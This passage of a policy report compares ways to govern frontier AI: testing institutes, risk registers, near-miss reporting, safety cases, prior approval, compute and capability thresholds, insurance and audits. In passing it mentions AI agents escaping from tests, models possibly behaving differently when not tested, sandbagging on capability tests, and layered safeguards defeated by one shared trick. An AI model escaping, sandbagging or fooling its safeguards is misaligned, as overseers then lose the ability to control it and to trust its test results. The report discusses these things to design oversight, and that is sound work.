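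The Commission may soon use these powers. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month, over the agents that had escaped from tests. The companies have a plausible defence, because the Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market. If the exemption covers these tests, European regulators can examine a model that customers use but not a more capable one that the company hasn't released. Tegmark's point about permission also applies in Europe, where a general-purpose model doesn't need approval before release.

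Britain has invested in testing AI models. Transformer reports that its AI Security Institute has nearly $90 million in funding, almost six times as much as CAISI, and more than three times the staff. Companies' safety reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none from CAISI, though this may partly reflect limits on what CAISI could publish. The British institute has no regulatory powers, so it can't stop a company from releasing a model it considers unsafe. In Transformer's view, it still has more influence within its own government than CAISI does, partly because its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister.

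China has more binding rules on AI than the United States, although Trump said in July that it had "virtually no controls." Companies there must register many public chatbots and label AI-generated content, and Democracy Now! quotes Tegmark on a recent crackdown on AI girlfriends. Rules about content are weaker evidence of control over catastrophic risks.

### Capabilities, incidents and politics

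If oversight followed capability, it should have grown steadily as models improved, and some of it did. The administration dropped its opposition to testing because of what Mythos could do, before the model had caused any known disaster. An unnamed source gave Axios the same reason for the request to OpenAI, saying that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. This is the best evidence that a government can respond to a measured ability before people die.

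CAISI's appropriation stayed at $10 million for three years, while the time horizons that METR measures grew from minutes to many hours. CAISI's authority didn't grow either, and it published less at the end of the period than at the start.

Incidents had a clearer effect in Europe, where the escapes seem to have prompted the Commission's planned investigations. In the United States, they led to the accord about ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Such a modest response fits the disaster explanation, since nobody died and most of the victims were technology companies. But California and the European Union wrote their laws before any of these incidents, so disasters can't explain the most binding existing rules.

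Politics best explains the form that American oversight took. It helped cut the government's access from 90 days to 30, led to Burns's removal from CAISI, and is why Hassett's comparison with drug approval ended in a voluntary scheme. It probably also affected who faced restrictions in June, though this is hard to prove because the order is secret. Officials paid attention to Mythos because of its capabilities, but the government's strictest action of the year was a response to a report about abilities that, according to Anthropic's evidence, cheaper models already had.

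## Rules that decide what is examined and who must prove safety

American officials restricted Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026 because of one report by Amazon researchers. Nothing had required the officials to work out which AI risks were largest, or to check whether older models could do the same things. A government can rely less on luck if the law requires officials to look for neglected hazards, or requires companies to report what they know or to show that a system is safe before they train or release it.

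### A duty to review catastrophic risks

American agencies must analyse the rules they propose, but they don't have to examine hazards they ignore. Livermore proposes a Catastrophic Risk Review to change this. The president would order OIRA, the White House office that reviews rules, to set up a working group. Each agency would send the group a plan for examining catastrophic risks within its mandate, and the public would comment. Within 300 days the group would recommend new rules or laws, and could propose research. It would look for measures whose benefits most exceed their costs. Once the group had cleared the backlog, a smaller review would continue at regular intervals.

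For hazard B, the rare catastrophe from the first section, someone would have to identify the $10 million measure and record that it was worth $142 million. An agency could still do nothing, but Congress and journalists could find out what it had turned down.

Livermore's models are two earlier attempts to influence what agencies work on. Under George W. Bush, OIRA sent a dozen "prompt letters". It used one to ask road safety officials to look at off-centre car crashes and another to ask OSHA, the workplace regulator, to study defibrillators at work. The letter on trans fat labels was perhaps the most successful. Under Barack Obama, the "regulatory lookback" gave every agency 120 days to submit a plan for reviewing its existing rules. The changes agencies eventually identified were expected to produce billions of dollars in net savings.

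Livermore acknowledges that both precedents have limits. Agencies may have put aside better projects to answer OIRA, and both exercises suited the president of the day, since Bush wanted to avoid looking hostile to regulation and Obama wanted to rebut the charge that agencies regulated too much. Agencies could also dismiss a prompt letter as one official's personal opinion, so Livermore wants a presidential order that covers the whole government. The larger weakness is that trans fats and car crashes already had an agency in charge of them, whereas advanced AI does not.

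Phillips-Robins proposes a lighter duty. Each relevant agency would send OIRA a yearly plan containing experts' estimates of how likely and how large its catastrophic risks are, the uncertainty in those estimates, and recommendations for the agency or Congress. He hopes publishing the plans would attract pressure from Congress and the public. He also wants agencies to stop ignoring risks just because their probability falls below an arbitrary cut-off.

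Livermore's own account of how agencies work gives reason for doubt. Agencies already have to hold yearly meetings to set priorities and send their plans to OIRA, and he says this has become "rote". About a third of regulations carry out explicit instructions from Congress, and most of the rest are routine updates, so a risk plan would compete for the little time that remains. OIRA is also short of staff, and Livermore warns that a review simply added to its existing work would probably not be thorough.

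Either duty would correct the failure to analyse inaction and make officials think about hazards that no recent disaster has brought to mind. But it would not give a stronger lobby to the people a rule protects, or give voters a reason to reward prevention.

### What became of the American guidance

Phillips-Robins also wanted to amend Circular A-4, the White House guidance on cost-benefit analysis, so that agencies would estimate catastrophic risks in numbers and then defend the result in words. The law professor Daniel Farber called the circular's advice on risks that nobody can quantify "in serious need of updating". When the budget office drafted a new version in 2023, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) asked it to cover catastrophic and existential risks, including those far in the future.

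The new Circular A-4 applied to proposed rules for less than a year, from March 2024 until the budget office restored the 2003 text in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. In E&E News' *Trump’s 10-for-1 regs order jettisons rulemaking revamp*, Susan Dudley, who ran OIRA under Bush, said that the revisions had "politicized regulatory analysis" and abandoned principles that several administrations had shared. Trump also revoked the Biden order that had started the revision, according to EPI's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*.

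The order that ended the circular (Federal Register, 2025) creates another obstacle. Under its ten-for-one requirement, an agency must generally offset a new rule's costs with savings from repealing old ones. The $10 million measure against hazard B would need $10 million of savings from other rules, however large its benefits. Regulations connected with national security, homeland security or foreign affairs are exempt. This gives officials a reason to treat AI as a security matter instead of building a civilian safety regulator.

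A president can abolish a review that a predecessor created by executive order. A statute requiring the review would be harder to undo, and Congress has already passed one that does this in part.

### National risk registers

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law in December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It requires the Department of Homeland Security to report to Congress on dangers that could set back civilisation, including accidents and attacks involving emerging technologies. The department published its first assessment in 2024 (Pielke, *Global Existential Risks*).

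The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published in July 2026, is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country.

| | British register | American assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | Two years for attacks, five for other risks | 30 years |
| Highly unlikely extremes | Left out | Included |
| Advanced AI | A "chronic" risk, assessed separately | One of the threats assessed |
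| How often | New editions in 2025 and 2026 | Every ten years |
| Responsibility | A lead department for each risk | One department coordinates the report |

The American law does more to make officials consider rare catastrophes, but its timetable is far too slow for AI because the next report isn't due until the end of 2033. It also requires recommendations for legislation to improve the assessment of these risks, but not for legislation to reduce them. Its other main requirement is a strategy for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe. So Congress has ordered the study that Livermore wants, but not the list of worthwhile measures that the study was supposed to produce.

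Britain's risk register has 95 entries. Officials score each one from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, and panels of outside experts challenge the scores. Every risk belongs to a lead department, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). That department must assess the risk and make sure somebody has planned for it. This addresses Livermore's complaint that no American agency clearly had the job of preparing for a pandemic.

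The scores are too coarse to calculate expected harm. Hazard B has about a 0.5 per cent chance of happening in five years, which would put it in the second-lowest band for likelihood. The lowest band covers everything below 0.2 per cent, so a 1-in-1,000 chance and a 1-in-a-billion chance get the same score. The impact scale stops at 5, and a national power cut and a pandemic both get that score. Switzerland's national risk analysis is more useful for calculating expected harm because it gives damage in francs and likelihood as a frequency, which readers can multiply together.

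British planners also use a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, which the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of the risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes. This is a sensible way to decide how many emergency supplies, such as sandbags, to buy, but it leaves out most of the expected harm from a hazard when that harm comes mostly from the extremes.

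Covid-19 showed that listing a danger in a risk register doesn't ensure preparation for the form it takes. British officials had ranked pandemics among the gravest risks for more than a decade, but they had planned for influenza. According to the 2017 register, a new infectious disease other than influenza might kill up to 100 people in Britain. Covid killed more than 200,000. The government now plans for all five routes by which a disease can spread and has held its largest pandemic exercise.

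AI could be misclassified in a similar way. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss of control over AI. The minister answered that the register treated AI as a chronic risk, meaning one that gradually erodes security or the economy, and that the science department's own AI risk register did include loss of control (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The July edition kept AI in the chronic category, alongside climate change. But the government defines an "acute" risk as a sudden emergency, and an AI that escaped and shut down hospitals would be one. Listing that scenario as an acute risk would mean publishing estimates of its likelihood and impact, which experts could then dispute.

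A register corrects neglect and clears up confusion about who is responsible. It does little about political incentives, because a minister can accept that a risk is serious and still spend nothing on it. Congress didn't raise the yearly appropriation for CAISI, the American testing centre, after the 2024 assessment.

### What made pilots report their mistakes

Reviews and registers are only as good as the information behind them, and companies hold most of the information about AI. Aviation faced a similar problem because pilots and controllers knew about dangerous mistakes that nobody else had seen.

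In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 it had NASA, which had no power to punish them, collect the reports instead. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless the case involves a crime or an accident. The system has since received about two million reports.

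Denmark offers a clearer before-and-after comparison. Its air traffic controllers used to file only about 15 incident reports a year because they feared punishment and publicity. In 2001 Parliament made reporting compulsory, kept the reports confidential and protected people who filed them, except in cases such as gross negligence. Controllers filed more than 900 reports in the first year. The increase came from the change in how the law treated people who admitted mistakes, not from a rise in danger.

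Denmark changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the protection and how much from the new duty. NASA's system relies on voluntary reports, which suggests that a duty to report isn't always necessary. Neither case proves that reports prevent crashes, because aircraft and training improved over the same period. But other airlines can now learn of a warning like United's.

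Aviation gives immunity for honest mistakes but not for deliberate or reckless acts. The usual objection is that immunity protects careless people, and aviation accepts that some people will escape a penalty they deserve. That trade-off is worthwhile when the information gained could save an aircraft.

### Near misses in AI

The agents' escapes from tests in July 2026 were AI's equivalent of United's near miss. Another developer could have learned from them, but California's law would probably not have required a report because nobody was hurt. A reporting rule for AI should therefore cover escapes that do no harm, just as aviation's reporting systems cover incidents in which the aircraft lands safely.

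Britain is considering something close to this. In October the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that the government was looking at how organisations could identify and report near misses, and was planning its response to AI agents that cause serious harm (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). A week later the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to help it learn from AI security incidents. The details would come in later rules (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). The House of Commons was considering the Lords' amendments on 24 November (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026).

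Aviation's reporting method would need adapting for AI, because NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but a report about a frontier model would identify its maker to anyone in the industry. Protection would have to come from law instead of anonymity. For example, a regulator could promise not to fine a company for an incident it reported promptly, and impose heavy fines for hiding one. Employees, like pilots, see mistakes first, and their managers may prefer that nobody outside hears about them, so employees would need their own protected channel for reports.

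Companies also have less reason than pilots to be frank. A pilot who ignores a fault may die in the next crash, but an AI company that admits to an escape may lose customers or be sued, while its rivals learn from its mistake without being harmed.

Another objection is that powers to collect information can grow too wide. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warns that the new clause would give the British government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Parliament could address much of this concern by defining an incident and setting the limits of an inspection in the law itself.

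### Notice of large training runs

Incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong. A government can learn about a new model earlier if developers must notify it before starting a large training run. President Biden's 2023 order on AI included such a duty, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that the duty depends on computing power because the amount is known before training. A regulator would prefer to select models by what they can do, but developers often discover that only afterward.

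Giving notice is a small burden for a developer, because only a few companies can afford such runs and each does one or two a year. It also lets a regulator prepare tests before the model exists.

Checking for unreported runs is harder. Belfield describes the idea of sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing. To enforce participation, governments could deny advanced chips to companies that refuse.

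The main objection to a computing threshold is that computing power is only a proxy for danger. Belfield assumes that the most capable models will keep needing the most computing, and accepts that better algorithms or training spread across many sites would weaken the case for it. A developer could also stay below the threshold by copying a strong model's abilities into a smaller one. Reports on what finished models can do would reveal some of these cases.

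Officials put off acting because they lack evidence, which compulsory reports and notices would provide. Reports of near misses would also give people examples to remember before anyone had died. But no one would have to use this information, and CAISI's tests of Fable seem to have had little influence on the decision in June.

### Safety cases

Under prior approval, a developer couldn't go ahead until somebody had judged the evidence, so it would matter less whether officials used the information. The developer would usually present the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A safety case breaks a main claim, such as that a reactor won't release dangerous radiation, into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

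Britain extended the method to offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Until then, inspectors had mostly checked platforms against detailed rules. Since the early 1990s, operators have had to identify what could cause a major accident on their own platform and show how they control it, and the regulator must accept the case before the platform can operate. No British platform has had a disaster on that scale since, but they are so rare that this is weak evidence that the method works.

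A safety case can also give false comfort. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was only about a year old, but nobody in the Royal Air Force had read it sceptically enough. An official review found that the contractor had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified", and that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. The review concluded that a careful analysis would have found the dangers behind the fire.

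A developer might argue that a frontier model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it wouldn't try. Tests can support the claim that a model is too weak, but that claim gets harder to defend as models improve. To show that a model wouldn't try, a developer would need evidence that it behaves the same when nobody is testing it, and developers have no reliable way to show this. An honest safety case for a very capable model would therefore depend heavily on its safeguards. Outsiders could attack those safeguards directly, as the Amazon researchers did with Fable's.

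### Approval before training or release

Belfield suggests that governments could build up to prior approval in steps. Developers would first give notice of a training run, later submit a risk assessment or safety case with the notice, and eventually need permission to begin. Companies already need permission for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Regulators could also decide whether a finished model may go on sale, and ask for more tests or stronger safeguards if the evidence was too weak.

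Approval at release would not have prevented July's escapes, which happened inside the companies. It would also come too late if thieves had already stolen the model. Approval before training avoids both problems, but nobody yet knows exactly what the model will be able to do. The evidence could cover only the developer's plans, such as how it will contain the model, protect it from theft and test it during training, and what result would make it stop. A further check before the developer uses the finished model inside the company would provide much of the missing evidence. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's AI rules, including controls on training and internal use, safety evidence before release and a power to stop.

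The law can't require certainty that a product is safe, so it would have to say how much risk is acceptable, with a far stricter limit for catastrophes than for ordinary faults. Phillips-Robins gives the example of a heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001 per cent chance of a serious long-term problem that the trials missed. A regulator who tried to rule out the worst case would reject it. Yet even if the problem would harm ten million people, the expected number of victims is only 100. The same rule would block every useful AI model.

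The most obvious cost of prior approval is delay. Suppose a new model would bring benefits worth $40 billion a year, so that a three-month delay costs $10 billion. Delaying two such models a year would cost $200 billion over ten years. On the superforecasters' figures, eliminating the ten-year risk of extinction is worth $1.7 trillion to Americans, so the reviews would have to remove about 12 per cent of that risk to justify the delays. If the risk is 1 per cent, they would have to remove only 0.6 per cent of it. The case for prior approval therefore depends much more on the size of the risk than does the case for incident reporting, which costs far less.

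Prior approval also favours large companies. A $500 million application can end a small nuclear reactor project, but Belfield expects frontier AI training runs to cost billions of dollars, so companies that can afford one can also afford the paperwork. If training became much cheaper, the same rules would begin to keep newcomers out, and established companies would have good reason to defend them.

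The hardest problem is whether regulators can judge the evidence. The Federal Aviation Administration approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 after leaving much of the checking to Boeing employees, and key FAA officials didn't understand how much power the new flight-control software had. Two crashes killed 346 people. The agency had certified airliners for decades, whereas no government has ever approved a frontier model based on a safety case. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists, according to Narayan, which is a start. Until regulators have enough people who can find the flaws in a developer's safety case, mandatory approval could lead them to certify a model as safe on weak evidence.

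Even so, moving the burden of proof to the company would correct more of the mismatch than a review or a reporting duty could. Today a model goes on sale if an American agency does nothing, but under prior approval it would stay off the market. The company would then have a strong reason to produce evidence of safety, and the agency could no longer avoid a decision by doing nothing.

Prior approval would not make officials judge risk any better, and it could make them err toward delay instead. A regulator who approves a dangerous model will face an inquiry, while the harm from delaying a good one is hard to see, as Huber said of screening. Prior approval would not keep politics out either. In the summer of 2026 the White House influenced which customers could use GPT-5.6 without any formal power to approve it, and a licensing law with vague standards would give a president a much stronger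 means of rewarding one developer and punishing another. Published criteria and a right of appeal would limit that. Congress would still have to pass the law over the objections of developers who don't want to ask permission, and those developers would fight it harder than a duty to report near misses.

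## Rules that set how strict and how well funded oversight is

A law that makes AI developers prove their models are safe must specify how safe the models must be, which developers it covers, how often someone checks on them and who pays for the checks. If legislators settle all this only once, oversight will match the risk only until the technology changes. Regulators of aircraft, reactors, workplaces and banks have tried to make oversight follow the risk, and some of their methods have failed badly.

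### One in a billion

Aviation has the best-known numerical limits on risk. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance for companies that design airliners, sets stricter limits for system failures that would do more harm.

| Worst effect of the failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Some discomfort, or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
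| Death or serious injury of a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

British officials derived the strictest limit from their work on the supersonic airliner Concorde in the 1960s. They thought severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, so they wanted all system failures together to cause less than one such accident per 10 million hours. Adding up every possible failure proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one per billion flight hours. The FAA has kept this figure because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe, though it doesn't treat it as a goal for the accident rate.

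A government could set limits for AI in the same way. Suppose it would accept a 1-in-a-million chance each year that someone loses control of a dangerous AI system. If there were ten developers and each could lose control in ten ways, each of those hundred possibilities would get a limit of 1 in 100 million. Each developer would know what it had to show, and voters could argue about the total. If the number of developers doubled, each limit would have to be twice as strict to keep the total the same.

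### Why nobody can count the failures

No manufacturer can test an airliner long enough to measure how often a one-in-a-billion failure happens. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight-control program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

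Fixing bugs during testing doesn't solve the problem. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell steadily as testers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest".

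Manufacturers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. Suppose an aircraft has three hydraulic systems, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing in a given hour. Engineers can measure a rate that high. If the three fail independently, the chance of losing all of them in the same hour is one in a billion.

The calculation doesn't hold if one event can disable all three. In 1989 fragments from a broken engine cut every hydraulic system on a DC-10 over Iowa, and 112 people died. The FAA therefore asks designers to look for shared causes such as fires and maintenance mistakes. It also generally requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. A calculated probability of one in a billion doesn't exempt a failure if experience suggests it can happen.

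An AI developer might make a similar argument about its safeguards. If the model's training, a filter and a separate monitor each missed 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests, and their failures were independent, only one in a billion would get past all three. But if all three depend on similar language models, the same trick might get past them all. Butler and Finelli doubt that even separately written conventional programs fail independently, and no feasible experiment could confirm independence at such low failure rates. A regulator should therefore have people attack the safeguards together before accepting a failure rate calculated by multiplying the three.

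### Nuclear safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines acceptable risk from nuclear plants by comparison with the other risks people face. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk of prompt death from other accidents. If other accidents kill 1 in 2,000 people a year, the limit is 1 in 2 million a year. A plant's operation should also add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of fatal cancer among people in the area.

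These goals were not a regulation, but they influenced the commission's decisions on whether to order changes at existing plants. NRC staff (1998) said the goals were meant to define "how safe is safe enough". The staff also noted that a yearly average can hide short periods of much higher risk, such as certain stages of a shutdown. An AI developer's risk could be similarly uneven if it ran its most dangerous tests in the few weeks before a release.

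The comparison gives politicians a standard they can explain to voters without putting a price on a life. It works less well for AI because it limits the risk to each neighbour rather than the total number of deaths, and an AI catastrophe could endanger everyone. A yearly risk of 1 in 2 million means an average of one death every 20 years among 100,000 people living near a plant, but 170 deaths a year among 340 million Americans.

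### A statistical certificate for AI

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose adopting aviation's approach for AI. A regulator would first publish an acceptable failure rate and the conditions in which it applies. The developer would then have to show statistically that its system stays below that rate.

One example is a car that brakes when its camera sees a pedestrian. A tester takes a picture of a pedestrian and makes many slightly altered copies, for example with added glare. For each copy, the tester records the model's confidence in the wrong answer it rates highest. If these scores follow a bell curve, the tester can use the curve to estimate how often the model would choose a wrong answer, even if it hasn't chosen one yet. The tester repeats this for many pictures, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. The tester doesn't need access to the model's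 inner workings.

The example is a proof of concept, and Levy and Perl don't report results for a real car. They set a limit of one failure in a billion hours, but they calculate the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, which makes such a small number impractical. A tester would need about 2.3 billion billion pictures to get the margin down to one in a billion with 99 per cent confidence, which would take 73 years at a billion pictures a second. A margin of 1 in 1,000 would take only about 2.3 million pictures, so the method is much better suited to finding common failures than to ruling out rare ones.

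It also has trouble with language models. When testers add random typing errors to text, the confidence scores often don't follow a bell curve, even after a mathematical correction, so the formal guarantee no longer holds. In one check the estimate was still close, at 94.44 per cent against a true figure of 94.61, but that gap of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as a one-in-a-billion limit. The certificate also doesn't cover deliberate attacks or unforeseen conditions, and Levy and Perl leave open the problem of regulating general-purpose models.

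Their first step would be useful even without the second, because a regulator who has to publish an acceptable failure rate before testing can't quietly change it afterwards to suit a popular product.

### Computing thresholds

Since regulators can't measure catastrophic risk directly, AI laws use triggers, which are measurable conditions that bring in stricter duties. The most common trigger is the amount of computing used in training. The European Union sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and California sets it at 10²⁶.

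Fixed computing thresholds become worse measures of risk over time. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A model that needed 10²⁵ operations when the law passed would need a ninth of that two years later, and would escape the stricter duties despite being just as dangerous. Meanwhile, companies with growing budgets would train more and more unremarkable models that exceed the threshold. Training figures also leave out the computing a model uses to answer a question, which can make it much more capable.

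A training-compute threshold has to fall over time if it is meant to keep covering models with the same abilities, and rise if it is meant to cover only the leading developers. Legislators should therefore decide what each duty is for. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer because many companies have one, so a duty to test for that ability needs a falling threshold. A duty to give notice of unusually large training runs could have a rising one.

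Companies also adjust their behaviour to stay below a threshold. In France, where many employment duties begin at 50 workers, an unusually large number of firms have 49.

The threshold for stricter oversight can also change for political reasons. After the 2008 financial crisis, American banks with more than $50 billion in assets automatically faced stricter oversight. Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive was among those who asked Congress to raise the threshold, and in 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion. The bank collapsed in March 2023, after reporting $209 billion in assets. The change had removed some of the tests and requirements that might have made its supervisors act sooner. Stricter rules might not have saved the bank, though, since supervisors had noticed serious problems and acted slowly.

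The European law is easier to revise than most. The Commission can change its computing threshold without new legislation, and can place a smaller model in the stricter category based on the model's capabilities. This flexibility helps only if officials use it, and an expiry date would force them to. For example, the threshold could drop by two-thirds each year unless the regulator published evidence for a different number.

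### Capability thresholds

A trigger based on what a model can do is closer to the actual risk. Several AI companies have policies that require stronger security or safeguards when a model has a dangerous ability. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could no longer rule out that the model had passed its threshold for help with biological and similar weapons. Acting when danger can't be ruled out is sensible when tests are imprecise, because the developer doesn't have to wait for proof. If proof were required, a measurement as uncertain as METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving could leave it unclear whether stricter duties apply.

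The main weakness of these policies is that companies write and revise them themselves. OpenAI's 2025 policy lets it relax some of its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Doing so would reduce protection just as the rival's model was adding to the risk. A law could keep the thresholds but let a regulator decide whether a model has crossed one and what must happen next.

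Developers could still cheat on a capability test, for example by training a model to do badly on it. The amount of computing used in training is harder to disguise, so a law could use both measures. A developer that carried out a large training run would have to allow tests, and the results would determine its other duties.

### Inspecting the riskiest places first

Regulators that oversee thousands of sites with few inspectors often use risk-based regulation, which sets rules, inspections and enforcement according to assessed risk. They score each site on how likely it is to break the rules and how much harm would follow, and inspect those with high scores more often.

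In 2005 the Hampton review, sponsored by the British Treasury, praised workplace and food inspectors for basing their work on risk. The government then required regulators in every field to follow their example. Gordon Brown, who led the Treasury, promised to replace "100% inspection" with this approach.

Demeritt, Rothstein and colleagues (2015), in *Mobilizing risk*, found that the two model regimes, for workplace safety and food safety, both schedule visits by risk, but only the workplace regime accepts some risk as a legal goal. British employers must protect workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". The test comes from mining law. In a 1949 case about a miner killed by a collapsing roadway, the court found that propping up every roadway would have been unreasonably expensive. Food businesses, by contrast, have had an absolute duty for almost 150 years to make sure the food they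 sell isn't harmful to health.

The difference affects what inspectors do. They still examine every slaughtered animal using a half-century-old checklist that includes many diseases that are now rare or hardly affect people. Officials have wanted a more risk-based system, but by 2015 European governments had agreed on one only for pigs.

Demeritt and colleagues used policy documents and about 20 interviews with regulators to explain why food was different. Unions and employers could negotiate over workplace safety, jobs and profits on behalf of their members, but nobody could accept a risk of food poisoning on behalf of every shopper, and supermarkets didn't want to argue for one in public. Pressure from ministers and European law couldn't explain the difference, because both regimes had faced it. Even when the government created a new food agency after mad cow disease, it kept the old legal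 duty.

Advanced AI resembles food in that almost everyone is exposed to it and no organisation can bargain for them all. If a law required only that AI be "safe", inspectors might likewise spend years on a fixed checklist while new dangers appeared. To avoid this, the legislature would have to state how much risk it accepts, even if that is unpopular.

There is little evidence that risk-based regulation reduces harm. Van der Heijden (2019), in *Risk governance and risk-based regulation*, reviewed 133 academic articles and found that only 21 examined such regulation in practice. Those articles raise concerns that regulators who concentrate on the highest risks may neglect small ones that build up over time, and that precise-looking scores can give officials a false sense of control.

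Risk-based oversight can fail when the regulator misjudges the risk, as happened in British banking. Tony Blair's government had reorganised banking regulation explicitly around risk. In early 2006 the Financial Services Authority judged that Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, was unlikely to fail. It planned its next full assessment for three years later and gave the bank no programme for reducing its risks. Northern Rock depended heavily on short-term borrowing from financial markets, which dried up in 2007. Customers queued to withdraw their savings in the first run on a British bank in about 140 years.

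Countries with other styles of supervision also had banking crises, so risk scoring can't have been the only cause. But the low score made things worse by reducing the inspections that might have corrected that score.

AI regulators can avoid this problem because they would oversee about ten frontier developers, not hundreds of thousands of kitchens. They could inspect every developer each year and use risk scores only to decide how closely to look. Van der Heijden describes a framework that separates the risk of an activity from how well a company manages it. For AI, good management should not offset the risk from a dangerous capability, since a well-run company can still be wrong about its own model.

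### When insurers reduce risk

Insurers could also tie oversight to risk, because they charge more when they expect larger claims. They may inspect a client, require safety measures or refuse coverage. But an insured company has less to lose from an accident and so less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when the insurer's influence outweighs moral hazard. Insurance helps most when companies would otherwise be too careless, for instance because they couldn't pay for the harm they might cause or because they underestimate rare disasters. The insurer must also be able to judge how careful the client is. The law should make clear who pays, since otherwise an insurer can save money by fighting claims instead of preventing accidents. Some cyber insurers, for example, have hired lawyers who buried damaging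 information about their clients' security failures.

Trout thinks frontier AI meets the first condition, because developers are racing each other and many founders are overconfident. He recommends a law that makes developers insure against catastrophes but not against routine errors. He favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. If one developer's accident would raise every member's costs, all of them would have reason to monitor the most careless. A developer could not meet the requirement by setting up its own insurer.

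Trout's main precedent is nuclear power. Since 1975 American reactor operators have had to share the cost of a major accident at any plant, but they pay only after it happens. According to Trout, they formed a mutual insurer and an effective body to police themselves only after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. This suggests shared liability alone isn't enough. It is weaker evidence for insurance, because the accident frightened the operators as well as changing what they paid.

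Insurers have no record yet of making frontier AI safer, so the argument that they would is based on theory and evidence from other industries. Trout also works for a company that insures AI, though it didn't fund the research. His case studies suggest that insurers can price dangers they know about but struggle to price those nobody has thought of.

The main limit on insurance is the size of the loss. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion. Hazard B, the catastrophe from the first section that has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of killing a million people, has an expected cost of $14.2 billion a year at the official American value of a life. An insurer that would pay at most $20 billion would expect to lose only $20 million a year, so its premium would reflect about 1/700 of the expected harm. It would still have a reason to prevent the disaster, but far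 too little to spend as much on prevention as the disaster warrants, and it would pay nothing for a disaster that killed everyone.

### Auditors and the companies that pay them

Auditors can examine confidential evidence without having to cover the losses. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit for frontier developers. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the second, they see more confidential material and examine the company as a whole, including models it uses only internally. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to audit at the top two levels.

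A regulator could also make oversight follow risk by requiring a higher level of audit as models become more dangerous. A yearly audit alone could be out of date within weeks. Brundage and colleagues also want a new release or serious incident to trigger another review, and old findings to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold.

Companies usually choose and pay their auditors, as they will under the White House Accord, and this creates a conflict of interest. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing its books and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid huge debts, and Enron went bankrupt the next year.

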